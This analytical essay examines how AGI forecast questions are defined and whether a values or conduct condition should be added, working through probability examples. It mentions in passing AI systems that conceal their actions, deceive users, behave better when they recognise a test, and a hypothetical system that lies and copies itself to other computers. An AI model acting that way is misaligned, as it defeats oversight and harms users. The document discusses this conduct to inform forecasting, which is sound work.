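- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question has a copy on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a system has to:

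- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, when someone gives it suitable robotic parts and instructions;
- average 90% on a broad question-answering test, with at least 75% on every task;
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer.

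Both questions require a unified system. For example, it should be able to explain its exam answers or describe its progress through the game, so simply bundling four specialised programs together would not qualify.

A third definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The milestone is reached when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists. A footnote in the post instead describes the milestone as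 beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which sounds harder, so it matters which wording a quoted date refers to.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on a milestone that comes before AGI, the automated coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group reserves "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The automated-coder dates below are Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's individual forecasts from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

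| Milestone | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 3, 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | October 26, 2026 |
| General AI | November 8, 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | October 26, 2026 |
| AGI, experts | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 | April–May 2026 |
| AGI, superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | – | April–May 2026 |
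| Automated coder, Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | – | April 2026 |
| Automated coder, Lifland | mid-2030 | – | April 2026 |

In a later update, the AI Futures Project says its timelines have become slightly shorter. As a cross-check, Kokotajlo compares events with *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028.

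The Metaculus dates can move quickly. In June 2026, the median for general AI was February 2033, so the date moved more than two years earlier in about four months. The release of GPT-6 Astra in between may be part of the reason, but the median doesn't show why forecasters changed their estimates. The experts' 2050 date also deserves some caution. They expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but METR had already put a preview of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

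None of these definitions has a criterion for alignment, so a values requirement can't explain the twenty-year gap between the November 2030 and 2050 forecasts. The gap presumably reflects a mix of who is answering and how much a system has to do, since passing four tests demands much less than doing every office job.

### Conduct without a criterion

A system's conduct can still affect the dates of all four milestones. Both Metaculus questions include a Turing test, in which a machine must convince people that it is human, so a system that always admitted to being an AI would fail however well it talked. A judge could also expose a well-behaved system by asking for something that developers train models to refuse, such as a plan for a burglary. Better alignment might therefore delay the date when a system meets this condition.

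The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires commercial availability, so a withheld system can't qualify, whatever it can do. This rules out GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld because of its conduct. An unreleased system could qualify on Metaculus, where the developer only has to describe the system and its capabilities publicly.

Whether an AI counts as an automated coder depends on what a company would choose, and that choice depends partly on trust. A company would be foolish to lay off the only people who can check its code if the AI sometimes conceals what it has done. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, thinks it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will be the bottleneck. He adds that these faults have made the tools less useful, so the trend in how much AI speeds up engineers should already partly reflect them.

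So a forecast date can depend on conduct even if the question's criteria don't mention it. This dependence is hard to see, and for the Turing test it goes in the opposite direction from what most advocates of a values criterion would want.

### The slowest condition

A system has to meet all four of Metaculus's conditions, so the last one to be met sets the date. Suppose, using invented dates, that systems can first pass the question-answering test in 2025, the programming test in 2026, the Turing test in 2028 and the model-car test in 2032. General AI then arrives in 2032. Faster progress in programming would not change that date. If systems could pass the model-car test five years sooner, in 2027, the date would move by only four years, to 2028, because they would still have to pass the Turing test.

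A trader on Manifold bet 500 units of play money against the easier question, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" requirement. Neither has much to do with what most people want to know when they ask about AGI. When that market opened, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI was October 18, 2025. By the end of that month it had moved to October 17, 2027.

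For the harder question, robotics is an obvious candidate for the slowest condition to meet. Longterm Wiki summarises a LessWrong post that compared AI systems with each criterion and found them closest on language and reasoning but behind on robotics and coding. The post is too old to show how well AI codes now. But if robotics is still the slowest condition, the 2030 median is largely a forecast about robots and a poor guide to when AI will be able to do office work.

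A fifth condition, that the system meets some standard of conduct, could leave the date unchanged or determine it entirely. If systems can first meet the standard in 2030, the date in the example stays at 2032, and nobody could tell from the date that the condition was there. If they can't meet it until 2036, the date moves to 2036, and news about robots no longer affects the forecast.

### Probability of meeting both conditions

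Forecasters don't know these dates, so they need probabilities. Let C be the date when a system first meets the capability condition, and V the date from which developers can make systems that capable meet the values condition as well. If they keep that ability once they have it, the mixed milestone arrives at

M = max(C, V),

the later of the two dates. It has arrived by year t only if both C and V have, so

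P(M ≤ t) = P(C ≤ t) × P(V ≤ t | C ≤ t).

The second factor is the probability that values are good enough by year t *given* that capability has arrived by then. It can't be more than 1, so adding a values condition either lowers the probability of AGI by year t or leaves it unchanged.

The median for the mixed milestone can be later than the medians for both of its conditions, so it would be wrong to use the later of the two. A forecaster who puts both medians at 2032 and considers the conditions independent should give the mixed milestone only a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance by 2032. Her median for it is the year by which each condition has a probability of about 71%, since 0.71² ≈ 0.5. The effect grows with the number of conditions. Four independent conditions with a 90% chance each have a joint chance of only 66%.

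The Forecasting Research Institute's results need the same multiplication, although they have nothing to do with values. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 50% chance that this happens by 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

Her overall probability reaches 50% when the second factor reaches 62.5%, halfway between its values of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065. If that factor rises steadily between those years, this happens around 2057. People who quote 2050 as the experts' median date therefore leave out a condition that moves it by several years.

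### Same headline, different beliefs

Here are three invented forecasters who expect different things by 2032. The last column is the chance of a system that has the required capability but doesn't meet the values condition.

| Forecaster | Capability | Values, given capability | Mixed AGI | Capable but misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 90% | 54% | 6% |
| Ben | 60% | 30% | 18% | 42% |
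| Cleo | 20% | 90% | 18% | 2% |

Ana and Ben agree completely about what AI will be able to do, and both would say 60% on a capability-only question. On a mixed question, which also covers values, their forecasts are 54% and 18%, and a reader would probably conclude that Ben is sceptical about AI progress. Ben and Cleo appear to agree on the mixed question, but they would want very different policies, because he thinks a dangerous system may well be here within a few years and she thinks powerful AI is a long way off.

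Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose Ana's forecast falls from 54% to 45%. She may have become less optimistic about capability:

0.50 × 0.90 = 45%.

Or she may have become less optimistic about values:

0.60 × 0.75 = 45%.

Her probability of a capable but misaligned system falls from 6% to 5% in the first case and rises to 15% in the second. An official who sees only the headline can't tell whether the danger has shrunk slightly or more than doubled.

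If Ana publishes both factors, anyone can multiply them to get the mixed forecast, but nobody can recover the factors from the product alone.

### When misconduct delays capability

Asking one group of people about capability and another about values, then multiplying their answers, works only if capability and values are independent, which they probably aren't.

Problems with conduct and later capability may go together, partly because misconduct can slow work on capability, as it did when OpenAI paused training in 2026. Capability may also come later if alignment turns out to be hard. A race between companies could produce the opposite pattern, because companies that hurry may reach high capability sooner and take less care over conduct.

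An example with two equally likely futures illustrates the size of the effect. Misconduct causes delays in the first pair of rows below, and haste causes misconduct in the second. Within each future, the two conditions are independent.

| Future | Capability by 2032 | Values by 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment is hard and causes delays | 40% | 20% |
| Companies race | 80% | 20% |
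| Companies take care | 40% | 90% |

In both pairs, the overall chance of capability is 60% and the overall chance of good enough values is 55%. Multiplying them gives 33%. But if misconduct causes delays, the right answer is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 40%,

and if haste causes misconduct, it is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 26%.

A forecaster therefore has to think about values in the futures where capability has arrived by 2032, and those futures may differ a lot from the average one.

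The AI Futures Project simplifies its forecasts by predicting what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It adopted this rule after discovering that its forecasters hadn't thought much about non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for them, but some forecasters were explicitly assuming that there would be none. The project thinks a forecast without slowdowns is more informative than one that includes guesses about how likely various slowdowns are.

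Their example of a slowdown is government intervention, and they don't mention misconduct. A company that stopped training because its model had misbehaved would presumably be going more slowly than was technically feasible, so the rule would exclude that delay too. Anyone who wants to know what will actually happen has to put the slowdowns back. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. If there were a 20% chance of a slowdown that cut this to 30%, the overall figure would be

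0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%.

Metaculus's questions have no such rule, so its forecasters should already allow for pauses and new laws.

However, the rule doesn't remove alignment from the forecast entirely, because misconduct can also be a technical obstacle. The group's simplest model concerns "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, so the time remaining is

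5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months.

Suppose that once uplift reaches 5, engineers have to spend so much time checking for deception that the doubling time rises to 10 months. The first two doublings still take 10 months, but the remaining growth takes 10 × log₂(19/4) ≈ 22 months, for a total of about 32. The automated coder arrives 11 months later, although nobody chose to slow down. This delay belongs in a forecast of the fastest feasible progress.

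The delay is hypothetical, and the inputs to the real forecast are rough. Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 lies between the results of a METR study and a survey of Anthropic's employees. The study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was probably too low, and the survey averaged 4, which Kokotajlo thinks was probably too high.

### One claim under five kinds of definition

Changing the definition of AGI can also reverse a verdict on whether it has *already* arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, tries to show this with a procedure called the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI).

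The procedure rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Could competent assessors agree on whether a system had passed?
2. Does the definition require breadth?
3. Does it state whether the system must set its own goals?
4. Does it specify the standard or comparison group?
5. Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies it, which outsiders can check it, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones gives no total score because a total would hide the disagreements the procedure is meant to reveal.

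The test claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The preprint considers it under five families of definition, which differ in what they count as an achievement:

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on a set of tasks | can pass, if the set is broad enough |
| Replacement of human labour | undecided without evidence of replacement |
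| Position on a ladder such as Google DeepMind's | below "Competent AGI" |
| A full profile of human mental abilities | fails, partly because of weak long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks | fails |

A sixth position holds that no shared definition is available or even desirable, so it gives no verdict.

The first and fourth families show how a small difference in wording can matter. "Better than a well-educated adult" might mean better at many tasks or at least as good in every major area of ability. The preprint also cites expert surveys in which two similar-sounding descriptions have median dates 69 years apart. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers have a median date of 2047, while full automation of labour doesn't reach even odds until 2116.

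The demonstration has serious limits, most of which Aguilera Briones acknowledges. One person chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did the scoring, and nobody has checked whether other assessors would give the same ratings. The claim is a reconstruction of a common argument, not a quotation. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra has since done well on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, so the last verdict in the table might be different today.

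The preprint establishes that one claim can get different verdicts under different definitions, which takes only one convincing case, but not how often this happens. It provides no direct evidence about mixed definitions, because none of the five families counts good values as an achievement.

### Writing a values condition

The first DAF-AGI criterion, that assessors could agree on who has passed, is still a useful test for forecast questions that include values. Assessors would struggle to agree on whether "the system is aligned with human values". They could agree much more easily on whether "the system makes fewer than one unauthorised payment per thousand jobs", though that covers only a small part of alignment.

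Even this narrow condition is harder to check than Metaculus's existing ones. A single demonstration is enough for the harder question's Turing test and its model car. This makes sense for a capability, because a system that has built the model once can evidently build it. One honest afternoon says little about a propensity. If the true rate of unauthorised payments is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent jobs is

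(1 − p)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that a system's violation rate is below one in a thousand, an assessor needs to see about 3,000 jobs without a single violation. A system with a rate of exactly one in a thousand would have about a 5% chance of completing that many without one. The jobs also have to resemble real ones, and the system mustn't behave better because it recognises a test.

Somebody then has to declare the result. Metaculus accepts a "confident credible statement" from the developers that a system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. Developers can probably be trusted about a programming score that others can reproduce, but they are much less suitable judges of whether their own product is honest. Experts may not satisfy everyone either. One user declined to bet in the Manifold market on weak AGI, which depends on agreement among industry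 experts, because such experts are "biased".

Money can make it harder to settle when AGI has arrived. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until OpenAI declared AGI and an independent panel verified the declaration. If the definition of AGI had included values, Microsoft would have had a financial interest in a finding that OpenAI's best system was misaligned, and OpenAI in a finding that it wasn't. The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and the remaining payments don't depend on technological milestones.

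A values condition can also stop being met. A company might release a well-behaved system in March and an update in June that deceives its users. The question writer would have to decide whether one good version is enough or whether good conduct has to last, say, a year. If it has to last a year, the date for AGI will be at least a year after the system's release.

### Predicting trusted use

Despite these difficulties, a mixed date might be the best predictor of when people will let AI work unattended. Suppose an AI can do a company's bookkeeping in minutes, but a person has to check every payment, which takes 40% as long as doing the work herself. The company saves 60% of her time. If the AI is trustworthy enough for her to check only one payment in twenty, checking takes 2% of the original time and the saving rises to 98%. The AI's bookkeeping skill is the same in both cases, but how far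 the company can trust it could decide whether the company still needs a full-time bookkeeper.

When forecasters care about economic effects, they already include conditions that aren't about mental ability, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's limit on cost. A system that did every office job well at a hundred times the price of a human would be a major scientific achievement, but it would put few people out of work. An employer who can't trust a system is in much the same position as one who can't afford it, so there is a reasonable case for setting a condition on conduct as well as cost.

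The comparison has a weakness, because employers can see a system's price but not its motives, and people may hand over control before a system deserves it. A company may dismiss its bookkeepers because its competitors have, especially if the AI's misconduct is well hidden, so mass unemployment could begin before the mixed date. The mixed date is a forecast of when trust would be *justified*, and economists would also need to know how careful employers are.

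How much a mixed date adds also depends on which kind of AI fault a person is employed to catch. If she is checking for ordinary mistakes, such as paying the wrong one of two companies with the same name, more capability would reduce them, so the capability date may already predict much of the change. The case for a mixed date is strongest for jobs where one deliberate act by the AI could do great damage, such as running a bank's payment system.

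### A warning that comes too late

The case against a mixed date is that it would not mark the arrival of a capable but misaligned system. In 2031, for example, a company might build a system that can do every job on the Forecasting Research Institute's list, but that also lies about what it has done and copies itself to other computers when it can. Because of that conduct, AGI would not yet have arrived on a mixed scale. A law due to start "when AGI arrives" would not take effect, and the famous forecast question would still be open. Someone waiting for "trustworthy AGI", as the AI-45° Law describes it, would have the same problem.

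Forecasts made before 2031 would mislead people too. If researchers discover that alignment is much harder than they thought, the probability of mixed AGI falls and its forecast date moves later. A newspaper could then accurately report "Experts push back AGI date" even though the experts had become much more frightened. Similarly, Ben's 18% sounds more reassuring than Ana's 54%, although he thinks a capable but misaligned system is seven times as likely as she does.

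Aguilera Briones distinguishes three purposes that help to explain the disagreement. A definition for forecasting should be tied to measurable trends. A definition for triggering precautions should react early, even if that causes some false alarms. A definition for settling contracts and other public disputes must give correct verdicts, so it can't allow those false alarms. A values condition does little for forecasting until there is a long record of comparable conduct scores, like the one METR has built for time horizons. Even METR's capability figures for GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mean much until METR stated how it treated cheating. For precautions, the condition is counterproductive because it adds missed alarms precisely when a system is both powerful and badly behaved.

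An advocate of mixing could reply that officials should have a second alarm for capable but misaligned systems. This would work, but it requires measuring capability separately, with a threshold that doesn't depend on values. Once officials have that measure, the mixed date no longer has to serve as the warning and becomes an extra statistic for people interested in trusted use.

Metaculus already asks about some consequences of AGI separately from its arrival. In October 2026, its forecast put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. For the US employment-to-population ratio at that point, the median forecast was 39.7%, and the middle half ran from 17.7% to 55.6%. Some of that uncertainty may be about whether employers will trust the systems. A question on conduct would help here, such as whether the first system to meet the capability criteria will also pass a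 stated test of honesty within a year.

The existing questions, on extinction and employment, are poor substitutes for one on alignment. A system could defraud millions of people without causing human extinction, and people might lose their jobs to an honest one. Forecasters also can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, because they would be dead. Far fewer people had answered these questions, with 168 forecasting on extinction and 28 on employment, compared with about 1,900 on when general AI would arrive.
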